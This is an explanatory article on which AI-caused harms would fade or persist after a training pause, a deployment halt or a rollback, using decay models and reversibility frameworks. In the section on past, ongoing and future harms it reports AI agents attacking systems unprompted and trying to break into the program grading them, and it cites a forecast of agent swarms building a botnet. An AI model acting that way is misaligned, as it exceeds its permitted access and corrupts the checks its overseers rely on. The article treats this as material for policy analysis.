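# Which AI-caused harms would fade after a halt and which would persist

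## What a halt would stop and what it would leave in place

Since 2023 researchers and politicians have proposed stopping some of the work on artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies called for at least a slower pace. A halt is any deliberate stop to the training, release or use of AI, which are three quite different activities. Some harms would end as soon as an AI system stopped running, but others would persist, as lead from petrol stayed in roadside soil long after drivers stopped burning it. Judging whether a halt's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks requires knowing which harms would persist, and that depends first on how AI systems are built and put into use.

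### Training, weights and deployment

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. The weights start out random. In training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next word, and the program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats across trillions of words from a corpus, a large body of writing that developers gather mostly from the web. Later rounds of training reward the model for helpful answers or for finished tasks, such as computer code that works. The biggest training runs use many thousands of chips for months, and lawmakers who want to single them out usually do so by the number of arithmetic operations they take.

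A training run produces a file of weights, and anyone with a copy of that file and enough computing power can run the model. Most leading companies keep the file private and sell access to the model, while some release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Deployment means putting a model to use, either by running it in a data centre to answer requests from the public or by building it into another product.

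People can keep using a model without training it further. A model that finished training last year works the same today because its weights do not wear out, and it will keep working as long as someone pays for the electricity.

Some of what AI use adds to the world each day is harmful, such as a wrong answer that a patient believes, a fraudulent message, or another machine-written page on the web. The amount added per day or per year is a flow, and what has built up, such as all the machine-written pages now online, is a stock. A halt acts on flows but leaves the existing stock in place, and that stock may or may not shrink afterward.

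### Five kinds of halt

A training pause stops developers from training new, more capable models but leaves existing ones in use. It needs a threshold below which training is still allowed, because people train small models all the time for routine tasks such as sorting mail. A ban on releasing weights is narrower, since developers may still train models and sell access to them but may not publish the weights. Such a ban can keep the next model in its developer's hands, but people who have already downloaded earlier models can still run them and pass them on.

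A deployment halt stops the use of existing models. It could take effect within hours at companies, since they control the computers their models run on, but it would hardly affect someone running an open-weight model at home. A long deployment halt would probably slow training too, even without a rule about training, because it would cut off the sales that help fund it.

Withdrawing individual models is a halt on a small scale, as with the June 2026 suspension of two models made by Anthropic. The effect depends on what users do next. If they switch to a rival model with the same faults, most of the harm continues.

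A rollback restores an earlier state by withdrawing models, deleting data or bringing back human work. It is the only one of the five that targets stocks. A government could attempt one without halting anything else, but the continuing flow would then start to rebuild the stocks that the rollback had reduced.

| Kind of halt | Arrival of more capable models | Publication of further weights | Harm from daily use | Harm already built up |
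|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Stops | Continues for models already trained | Continues | No direct effect |
| Ban on releasing weights | Continues | Stops | Continues | No direct effect |
| Deployment halt | Continues, unless the halt covers training too | Continues, unless release counts as use | Stops, except on private copies | No direct effect |
| Withdrawal of one model | Continues | Continues for other models | Stops for that model | No direct effect |
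| Rollback | Continues | Continues | Stops where it removes models | Shrinks where repair is possible |

The top row matters most for the public argument because most people who talk of pausing AI mean a training pause. Such a pause would end few of today's harms. It would save the electricity that large training runs consume and give developers less reason to collect more text. But the harms people now report come overwhelmingly from models already in use, which would stay in use. The harm could even grow during the pause, because more people might take up the existing models, companies might build new products on them, and developers could still start selling a model that had finished training the week before unless the rule also covered release.

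### What the actual proposals would stop

The best-known proposal for a training pause, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all AI laboratories in March 2023 to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop. If they had, stronger models would have come somewhat later, but GPT-4 would have stayed in service, and any harm people did with it or suffered from it would have continued.

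In September 2026 the heads of four AI companies supported slowing AI development rather than halting it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that safety work can keep up. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Amodei first wants each company to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

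Amodei writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The closest he comes there to proposing a halt is a call for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. His plan would therefore delay more capable models but would not change the harm that present-day chatbots are doing. He thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk from more capable models.

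The company heads were repeating a phrase their staff had already used. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down. Their request would not by itself stop anything, since it was for tools that, in their view, the world does not yet have.

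The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further and is harder to classify. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the U.S. Congress on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning a system that outdoes people at most mental tasks, or one that would be able to wipe out humanity or strip people of power by its own plan. Developers would also have to stop work, for a time, on systems trained with 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) or more operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had set clear rules. From then on, any company that builds or sells such systems would need a charter from the department. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’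 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). On this description, the bill combines a training pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and today's chatbots would stay on.

Another clause may change that, because it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), points out that the sponsors' own press release credits today's models with automating such research. Schlangen is hostile to the bill, but the point rests on the wording and looks sound. Another listed trait, the capacity to deceive humans, might cover much weaker systems. If courts read the clause literally, the Act would amount to a deployment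 halt for the strongest existing models, and its ban on possession would make it an offence even to keep their weights.

The plan also included some rollback. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before the final text, charged the new agency with supervising the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities from other systems.

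The Act has not become law, and it faced long odds from the start, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). In November, Reason reported, Casar spoke of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. Such a bill would stop one way of doing AI research but leave every current service running.

Other proposals act indirectly. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would pause construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI. Existing centres could keep training and serving models, though growing demand for computing would constrain both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* contains the full text of an example treaty under which states would delay superintelligence until someone can develop it safely.

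### Past injury, continuing condition, future danger

Sanders and Amodei worry most about what later systems might do, so their plans deliberately leave most present services alone. The term "AI harm" causes confusion when other people take it to mean something that has already happened to them or is happening to them now. A halt would affect past, ongoing and future harms differently.

A halt would not undo harm that has already happened. One example is what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, one of the two developments that persuaded him to call for a slower pace. A swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. By his account, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Any compensation owed to the people affected would be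 owed whether or not AI development continued.

He fears the next swarm. In September he wrote that within six to twelve months, a swarm with greater capabilities and similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under remote control, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A training pause bears directly on this future danger, because the swarm he describes would need to be more capable than the one that caused the incident. How likely it is is a matter of judgement. He is extrapolating from a few incidents and a fast recent trend, and he knows the systems well but has a large stake in how governments treat them.

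If AI agents did build the botnet, it would keep harming people day after day. Switching off the agents would not remove the malware from the infected machines, which other criminals might use. By then a training pause would make little difference, and even after a deployment halt the machines would still need cleaning up.

Confusing injuries with conditions leads to mistakes in both directions. Anyone who cites last year's frauds as a reason for a halt still has to show that a halt would prevent further frauds. Anyone who calls a halt pointless because the damage is done may be mistaking a condition that people could still end for an injury that they can't undo. The two are easy to confuse because injuries often turn into conditions. A fraud victim loses his savings in a minute and may then be poor for the rest of his life.

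Strictly speaking, only harms that are conditions can persist. For a danger, the questions are whether the halt would prevent it and what kind of condition it would leave behind if it happened anyway.

AI-caused harms fall into four classes, according to what happens to them once the AI stops. Some end immediately, as when a company switches off a chatbot that has been giving customers wrong advice. Some fade without help, like a false rumour that people gradually forget once no program is spreading it. Some last until someone repairs them, such as a false entry that an AI system has made in a person's credit record. Others cannot be repaired, such as the loss of privacy when medical files leak to an unknown number of people.

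Whether a harm counts as fading or lasting depends on how long people can wait. If a harm would take eighty years to fade, the people living with it now need it repaired.

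## How to test whether a harm would fade

Placing a harm in one of the four classes requires predicting what will happen to it once the AI stops. That prediction can be made by answering six questions. As an example, suppose sellers on a shopping site use a chatbot to write fake customer reviews, and a government is considering a deployment halt.

1. What is the stock? It should be something people could count, at least in principle. "Damage to trust" is too vague, but the number of fake reviews on the site will do. So will the number of shoppers who no longer believe any review, which is a separate stock and may last longer.
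2. What adds to it? Chatbots do, but some sellers also pay people to write fake reviews by hand, and a halt would probably send those people more work.
3. What removes it? Moderators delete fakes, and old reviews sink below newer ones until nobody reads them.
4. Does removal continue after the halt? If the site relies on an AI model to spot fakes, a halt that covers this model stops the removal as well.
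5. Is there a threshold below which recovery fails? Once most honest customers have given up writing reviews, newcomers find little worth reading and write none themselves. The site could then stay useless after the last fake has gone.
6. Can repair work, and who would do it? The company could delete every review from the affected years, but it would lose the honest ones too, and it would have to want to.

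Anyone who cannot name the stock cannot answer the rest, and a claim that the harm will persist is then only a guess.

### Inflow, removal and half-life

One equation covers the questions about inflow and removal:

dS/dt = u − kS

S is the size of the stock, and dS/dt is how fast it changes. The inflow, u, is the amount that arrives per year. The removal rate, k, is the fraction of the stock that disappears per year, so with 1,000 fake reviews and a k of 0.2, the site is losing them at a rate of 200 a year.

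While the inflow u stays constant, the stock approaches u/k, the level at which removal equals inflow. If a halt brings u to zero, the stock after t years is S₀e^(−kt), where S₀ is the stock on the day of the halt. The stock then loses the same fraction each year. Its half-life, the time it takes to fall by half, is ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k. For the fake reviews, the half-life is three and a half years.

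| Half-life | k per year | Stock that an inflow of 100 a year builds up | Left after a six-month halt | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 36 | Levels off at about 3 | Practically nothing | Nothing |
| Five years | 0.14 | Levels off at about 720 | 93% | 6% |
| Infinite | 0 | Grows by 100 every year | 100% | 100% |

A six-month halt clears the one-week stock completely and barely reduces the five-year one. A longer half-life also lets more build up. From the same inflow, the five-year stock grows about 260 times as large as the one-week stock, so the biggest accumulations tend to be the ones that a halt clears most slowly. But the one-week stock refills as fast as it drained, so it would be back at its old level within a few weeks of the end of the halt.

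Few halts would stop the inflow completely. If private copies of open-weight models kept up a fifth of the inflow, the stock would settle at a fifth of its old level, however long the halt lasted. If the halt also stopped AI tools that had been doing half of the removal, the stock would settle at two-fifths of its old level.

Methane and carbon dioxide are a physical example of the difference. Both build up in the air and warm the planet. Chemical reactions in the atmosphere destroy methane with a half-life of about eight years, so most of the excess would be gone a few decades after emissions stopped. Within decades, oceans and plants absorb much of the carbon dioxide that people emit, but the rest leaves far more slowly, and roughly a fifth of the original amount is still in the air after a thousand years. No single value of k describes this decline, because carbon dioxide behaves like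 several stocks with different half-lives.

Many AI harms probably fade quickly at first and then more slowly. Most people who believe a machine-written rumour may drop it within a month, while a few believe it for life. Projecting forward from the half-life measured in the first few weeks would badly underestimate how much harm remains after ten years.

### When recovery fails below a threshold

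The equation also assumes that k stays the same whatever the size of the stock. If it does, removing the cause always returns the system to its old state eventually, unless k is zero. But some systems do not return even when no cause is still acting on them, which is called hysteresis.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, offers a worked example. The stock is something valuable here, and the harm is its loss. Battu calls it adaptive capacity, the ability of a worker, a firm or a whole economy to cope with unfamiliar problems. People maintain it by exploring, which means diagnosing faults, trying alternatives and revising their own work. An AI system that hands over finished answers takes some of that exploration away. The law of motion is

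dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z, with s = s₀ − αa

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Battu's example |
|---|---|---|
| z | Adaptive capacity, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
| a | Intensity of AI use, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
| s | Exploration that people do themselves, from 0 to 1 | 0.85 without AI, 0.25 at full AI use |
| s₀ | Exploration without AI | 0.85 |
| α | Exploration that full AI use displaces | 0.60 |
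| η | Speed at which exploration builds capacity | 4 |
| ρ | Speed at which capacity decays without exploration | 1 |
| γ | How strongly rebuilding depends on the capacity that is left | 2 |

The first term is rebuilding and the second is decay. With γ at 2, halving an already low capacity halves decay but cuts rebuilding to about a quarter, so below some capacity decay exceeds rebuilding. Battu assumes this because people rebuild a weak skill with the help of mentors, routines and institutional memory, which disappear along with the skill.

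Capacity is constant when dz/dt = 0. This happens at z = 0 and, with γ = 2, wherever z(1 − z) = ρ(1 − s)/(ηs). Without AI, the right-hand side is 0.15/3.4, or 0.044, and the solutions are 0.954 and 0.046. Capacity returns to 0.954 after a small disturbance. The lower solution is a tipping point. Even after everyone has stopped using AI, capacity just below 0.046 sinks towards zero, whereas capacity just above it climbs back to 0.954.

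Decay exceeds rebuilding at every level of capacity whenever exploration drops below 0.5, which in the example means AI use above 0.583. If an economy with a capacity of 0.954 switches to full AI use, its capacity falls to 0.046 after 5.1 time units.

Recovery takes longer the closer capacity is to the threshold when AI use ends. If AI use ends after four time units, capacity is at 0.10 and takes a little under six units to return to 0.90. If it ends after five, capacity is at 0.05 and takes about twenty. If it ends after 5.2, capacity never recovers. An observer would at first see almost no difference between the last two cases, because capacity rises or falls very slowly near the threshold. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) quotes a similar warning by Rosier and colleagues (2021) that,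 without prior knowledge of a system, the only general way to find out whether it has passed a tipping point is to reverse the pressure on it and see what happens.

The threshold also depends on how complete the halt is. If AI use fell to one half instead of zero, the threshold would be 0.29, which full AI use reaches in a little over two time units.

These numbers do not describe a real economy, because Battu did not calibrate the model and its time units do not correspond to months or years. The result also depends on γ being above 1. If γ were 1 and everything else stayed the same, full AI use would lower capacity no further than 0.25, and capacity would recover whenever AI use ended. Raising γ to 3 lifts the threshold to 0.24, which capacity would reach after about two time units of full AI use. Nobody has measured γ for any profession. The sign of α is also uncertain, since a system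 that makes users propose a diagnosis before it answers might increase exploration.

Battu proposes an experiment that could settle part of this. Researchers would bring several groups to the same level of AI use, some after long heavy use and some not, and then give everyone unfamiliar problems to solve unaided. If only current use affected the scores, the model would not need a stock. If past use mattered, researchers could retrain some groups to see whether that closed the gap.

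Until someone runs it, the model is mainly useful for showing what to look for. A threshold is plausible where people need what they have lost in order to rebuild it, as with the honest reviewers on the shopping site or, in a related economic model, a society's shared knowledge. In such cases, a late halt can be worth far less than an early one. The simple equation is the better guide where rebuilding needs only time and effort.

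### What repair requires

Repair can take less work when recovery continues without help past a threshold. In Battu's example, retraining would only have to lift capacity from 0.04 to 0.06. Most repairs, however, have to bring about the full recovery, and that requires more than someone willing to do the work.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration after a single action by an AI agent, such as editing a file or sending a message. A full record of the earlier state must exist, someone must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. These conditions carry over well to larger harms. A credit bureau that kept the old version of a file can delete a false entry, but a lender may already have refused someone a mortgage because of it.

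The experiments also show that a successful restoration can do damage. An agent edited a text file, and then a colleague changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both changes in all four versions of the test. A program that merged the changes kept the colleague's paragraph. When both edits fell on the same line, it left the file alone for a person to sort out. The longer an AI system has been in place, the more work people will have built on what it did, and the more a simple return to the old state would destroy.

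Cost and willingness matter as much as technique in reversing a harm. Buhr and colleagues cite the ecologists James Miller and Brandon Bestelmeyer, who observed that whether a change is reversible often depends on money and public support. Some harms weaken that support. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* includes "instantaneous or irremediable" among its criteria for giving a risk priority. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts this criterion for harms that people can deal with as they appear. But it argues that mass persuasion by AI may look remediable beforehand and turn out not to be, because the people who would have to reverse it would have been persuaded not to.

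If repairers also remove a fraction r of the stock each year, the total removal rate becomes k + r, and the half-life falls to ln 2/(k + r). A stock that would never shrink unaided has a half-life of 1.4 years once repairers clear it at a rate of 0.5 a year. While the inflow continues, though, they never finish, and the stock settles at u/(k + r). This is a reason to combine repair with a halt, so that the expense of repair eventually ends.

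### The four classes in full

Climate scientists have already had to decide how long a change must last to count as irreversible. As Buhr and colleagues report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used to call a change irreversible if natural recovery took substantially longer than the change itself. It now compares recovery time with whatever time scale is of interest. The newer definition suits AI better because software can do harm in a second that takes a week to repair, and under the older one, nearly every such harm would count as irreversible.

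Two climate studies in their review distinguish a political horizon of less than a hundred years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. For most AI harms, a shorter limit of twenty years makes sense because it leaves time for slow recoveries, and most of the people harmed will still be alive to benefit.

| Class | The stock after the halt | What puts a harm here |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with the source | There is none, or its half-life is days or weeks | The harm needs the AI to keep running |
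| Fades without help | It falls by nine-tenths or more within twenty years, which means a half-life of about six years or less | Removal continues after the halt, and the stock has not crossed a threshold |
| Lasts until repaired | It stays, grows, or shrinks too slowly | A known repair would work, and someone has the means to do it |
| Cannot be repaired | It stays, grows, or shrinks too slowly | No known action would restore what people lost, or nobody has the power to take it |

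"Without help" means without any effort beyond what people would make anyway. Deleting fake reviews counts as ordinary removal when moderators do it as part of their normal work, but a special campaign to purge the site counts as repair. Compensation does not count as repair, so if a patient dies after following a chatbot's advice, the death belongs in the last class even if a court awards the family money.

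A harm belongs in the last class when nobody who could repair it is left, or when those who would want it repaired have permanently lost the power to make that happen. Unwillingness alone is not enough. If a company could correct its records but refuses, the harm lasts until repaired, and the remaining problem is how to make the company act.

A harm's class depends on the type of halt as well as on the harm itself. A fraud that needs a running model stops when a deployment halt shuts the model down, but continues under a training pause. Many harms also have to be split into parts before anyone can classify them. For example, false reviews might fade in a few years, while a seller they drove out of business stays bankrupt. A harm's class can also change if someone invents a repair or a fading stock falls below a threshold.

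### Existing rankings of reversibility

Several people have tried to rank harms by how easily they reverse, though none set out to predict what a halt would do. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) ranks eleven broad categories, with environmental harm as the most irreversible and financial or occupational harm as the least. It also gives each category a rough duration, such as medium-term, which means one to ten years.

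The categories are too wide for the ranking to be very reliable. It places damage to physical infrastructure, such as a broken bridge, above physical or medical harm, which includes both death and injuries that heal in a week. Khan and Prithula support the order with descriptions but give no measured recovery times. Some of the notes also seem to be in the wrong rows. The one beside infrastructure is about data breaches, and the one beside psychological harm is about economic damage.

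The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the version in force from April 2023, sorted automated decisions about the public into four levels by impact and reversibility. Decisions at the lowest level had little or no impact, and their effects were often "reversible and brief". Decisions at the highest level had very high impact, and their effects were often "irreversible and perpetual". The scale thus tied permanence to severity, but the severity of a harm often doesn't match how long it lasts. If a system wrongly refuses a permit for a street party, the damage is small, but nobody can undo it once the day has passed. If a system wrongly stops a benefit, a family may go without food for a week before the benefit resumes in full.

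The current questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026), counts reversibility and duration as two of many factors in a total score. Two systems can therefore get the same total when only one of them does permanent harm. Under the tool's instructions, officials also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a harm of unknown duration gets the same score as one of the mildest kind.

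The Systemic Irreversibility Baseline is the proposal closest to a test. A harm crosses the baseline if it meets three conditions: nobody can return the affected system to a working equivalent of its earlier state, the harm changes trust or standing across many decisions, and it spreads faster than any central body can correct it. *Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) uses the baseline to choose a legal response: ordinary remedies for reversible harms, strict liability for local irreversible harms, and advance safeguards for systemic ones. It leaves job losses from automation that works as intended to economic policy.

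This is a sensible way to choose among legal tools, but it is little help in judging whether a harm would persist. Spreading faster than correction concerns how quickly new harm is added, and a rumour can spread faster than any correction and still be forgotten within months. The definition of "effectively irreversible" also depends on whether restoration is feasible within "governance-relevant time horizons", so a regulator who thinks in five-year terms and one who thinks in thirty-year terms could classify the same job losses differently.

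Waghmare and Sufi have the most precise scale, with five levels from no effect to irreversible. They labelled 536 software tools that agents can use, and then Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI assistant. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft labels, 67 were more pessimistic and six were less so. Because he mostly approved the assistant's suggestions in batches, these counts do not measure how accurate the labels are. Much of the disagreement came from unstated assumptions, such as whether outsiders would notice the change and who could reverse it.

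Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the labels in practice. When they closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box and then reopened it, the draft came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. If recovering a draft can depend on the browser, a single rank for all "reputational harm" is unlikely to mean much. Their levels also don't cover harms that fade by themselves, because they are based on what an agent or a person can restore.

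### Three common mistakes

People often call a change permanent when it is only slow. Even specialists are careless about this. Of the 91 environmental studies in the review by Buhr and colleagues that relied on the idea of reversibility or irreversibility, about three-quarters never defined it. Officials who mistake a slow-fading harm for a permanent one may abandon people whom ten years of support would have helped, or ban something whose damage would have faded. Giving a half-life, or even a range such as "between three and fifteen years", prevents this confusion and lets others check the claim.

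Another mistake is to ignore repair. A k of zero means that waiting will not reduce the harm, but repair still might. Malware on a hijacked computer does not decay, for example, but a technician can remove it in an afternoon. Planners can also make the opposite mistake of counting on a repair that nobody has tried or paid for.

The third mistake is to compare the present with the past instead of with what would have happened without AI. Suppose a country had 10,000 translators before chatbots arrived and has 5,000 now. If cheap travel, better schooling in English and older software would have reduced the number to 8,000 anyway, AI accounts for 3,000 of the loss, and a return to 8,000 after a halt would be a full recovery. Climate modellers avoid this mistake by comparing two simulated worlds. Schwinger and colleagues (2022), in a definition collected by Buhr and colleagues, count a change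 as reversed when the climate returns to the normal range of a world that never overshot its target, even if that world has warmed in the meantime.

Researchers can't observe what would have happened without AI, so they have to estimate it. They can extend the trend from before chatbots spread, or look at regions and professions that use AI very little. Both methods become less accurate every year, as the pre-chatbot trend gets older and fewer regions and professions use little AI.

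## Harms that need a running service

Harms that depend on hosted models, which run only on their providers' computers, are the most likely to stop when a deployment halt begins. Fraud, attachment to chatbots, electricity use and the discovery of software flaws depend largely on these models, but each has some effects that would last without them.

### Fraud and abusive images

Criminals use hosted models to write convincing messages, imitate voices and make sexual images of real people, including children. Providers try to block such requests, but some get through. A deployment halt would end this use at once, though people could still make such material with downloaded models.

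Fraud itself would fall by less. A scammer who has spent months winning a victim's trust with a chatbot's help could write the last few messages himself, and others would go back to the scripts and hired writers they used before. Police rarely record whether a scammer used a chatbot, so the size of the fall is hard to predict.

The halt would also remove some defences. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. This is a single case, reported by the company that sells the model. Many banks also rely on older statistical filters, which a halt on language models might not affect.

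The lasting harm from past frauds is mostly lost money. A refund fully repairs this harm if it arrives before the victim misses the rent or sells their house.

Images are harder to deal with because people copy them. Many platforms compare uploads with shared databases of digital fingerprints of known abusive images, and this would keep working without any language model. Copies on public sites might therefore disappear fairly quickly. Copies on private devices may never disappear. Anyone who has one can share it again, and the person in the picture can't find out who has seen it.

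### Attachment to chatbots

Some people treat a chatbot as a friend or partner. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which chatbots relieved loneliness, but also a long-term experiment in which heavier use was associated with more loneliness, more dependence and less contact with other people. A deployment halt would end both effects, but would also cause grief. Companies have already caused such grief many times by changing or closing their services, and researchers have studied it.

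The Replika app gives each user a personal AI companion. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and the share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts).

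The share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month, except on one day. The researchers collected posts only up to the end of February, so the distress may have lasted longer. On 24 March the company let users who had joined before February restore the old version, so nobody can now tell how long their distress would have lasted without that change.

The figures probably exaggerate how many users were upset. Total posting quadrupled after the change, and upset people had more reason to post than contented ones. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that a program had classed as sad and found that 65 expressed sadness outright and 40 linked it to losing the companion.

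Do and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 19 changes and closures. They used programs to detect expressions of distress in seven million posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after, and adjusted for trends in three Reddit communities that the events did not affect. After an average event, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10%, suicidal thoughts by 11.5% and stress by 6%. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain enough that there may have been no rise.

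Stress then fell by about 0.4% a day. At that rate it would return to its earlier trend after about 15 days, one day after the data end. Do and colleagues found no such decline in suicidal thoughts, which initially rose much more when users lost something the relationship depended on, such as the companion itself. A deployment halt would be a loss of this kind. Loneliness rose more sharply when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations, but the difference would have vanished after about ten days.

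OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o shows how strongly people can feel about a general-purpose chatbot. The Decoder reported that the company removed the model from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025, restored it after protests and set its final shutdown for 13 February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% contained signs of attachment, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, and one student told OpenAI's head that the replacement was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Because the 27% is a share of protest posts, it doesn't show how common grief was among all users or how long it lasted. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a comparison in which Replika's change drew more sadness than OpenAI's switch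 to GPT-5.

Users who lose one service often transfer their attachment to another. When the companion app Soulmate closed, users surveyed by the researcher Jaime Banks often tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

Recovery may also depend on whether users expect the companion to return. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of companion communities, describes users who thought a change was reversible and got stuck trying to fix it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves found more closure. A six-month halt that governments might extend could therefore be harder on attached users than a permanent one.

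No study has followed users long enough to measure how quickly their grief fades after they lose an AI companion. The best indirect evidence is a survey in which Replika users rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn various losses. They gave their companion 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. If they judged their own feelings correctly, most would probably recover within months, as most people do after losing a pet. If the loss led a user to suicide, that harm would be permanent.

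### Electricity and emissions

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. That was about 1.5% of world demand. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3% of world demand.

These totals include email, video and everything else that data centres do, but AI is the fastest-growing part. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity demand from all data centres rose by 17% that year. BusinessGreen's *IEA: Electricity use from AI data centres surged 50 per cent in 2025* reports that use by AI-focused centres rose by 50%.

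A deployment halt would end most of AI's electricity use within hours, although owners might rent out the idle chips for other computing. During a training pause, growing use of existing models could soon consume as much electricity as the pause had saved.

A halt would not undo the warming from carbon dioxide already emitted. At the world average of roughly 0.45 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, data centres' electricity use in 2025 produced about 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, a little over half a percent of that year's emissions from fossil fuels. That is enough to warm the planet by about one ten-thousandth of a degree Celsius. The warming hardly declines for centuries, even as the concentration of the gas falls, because the oceans then take up less heat.

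Machines can remove carbon dioxide from the air, but at several hundred dollars a tonne, removing that year's emissions would cost on the order of a hundred billion dollars. Nobody has built such machines at close to the necessary scale.

New power plants would also outlast a halt. The IEA reports that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, driven by data centres, and were set to spend 75% more in 2026. Utilities are adding power plants to supply the new centres, and a gas plant can run for thirty years or more. After a halt, its owner would look for other customers. Emissions would fall if the plant replaced an older coal plant and rise if its cheap power discouraged someone from building a wind farm. Solar and nuclear plants built for data centres would keep producing clean power, so the leftover plants could raise or lower emissions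 overall.

### Software flaws that AI has found

AI did not create most of the software flaws it finds. A programmer may have introduced a flaw twenty years ago, and it did no harm while nobody knew of it. Once someone finds it, the software's maintainers have to fix it before attackers learn to use it. The relevant number is therefore how many known flaws remain unfixed.

Researchers register publicly known security flaws in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). By one count, it gained 97,664 entries in 2026 up to 14 November, up from 48,150 in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck's count had passed 100,000 by 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (2026), published by KIberblick, a German news site about AI, reports both counts and notes that VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to AI-assisted searching.

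Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of catalogued flaws. That share has stayed steady, but the number of exploited flaws has grown as the total has doubled. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*.

Anthropic uses its models to scan open-source software and reports what they find to the software's maintainers. It publishes enough data to estimate how fast maintainers clear the backlog. Openwall (2026), a security website, preserved the May totals, and Anthropic's public ledger (2026) gives the November totals.

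| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In 164 days, Anthropic reported 3,491 more findings and maintainers patched 532. That is a removal rate of about 0.4 a year relative to the average backlog, which gives a half-life of about 21 months. If reports had stopped on 2 November and maintainers had kept patching at the same rate, half the backlog would still be open in August 2028.

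The real half-life may be shorter. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, so some describe flaws that don't exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

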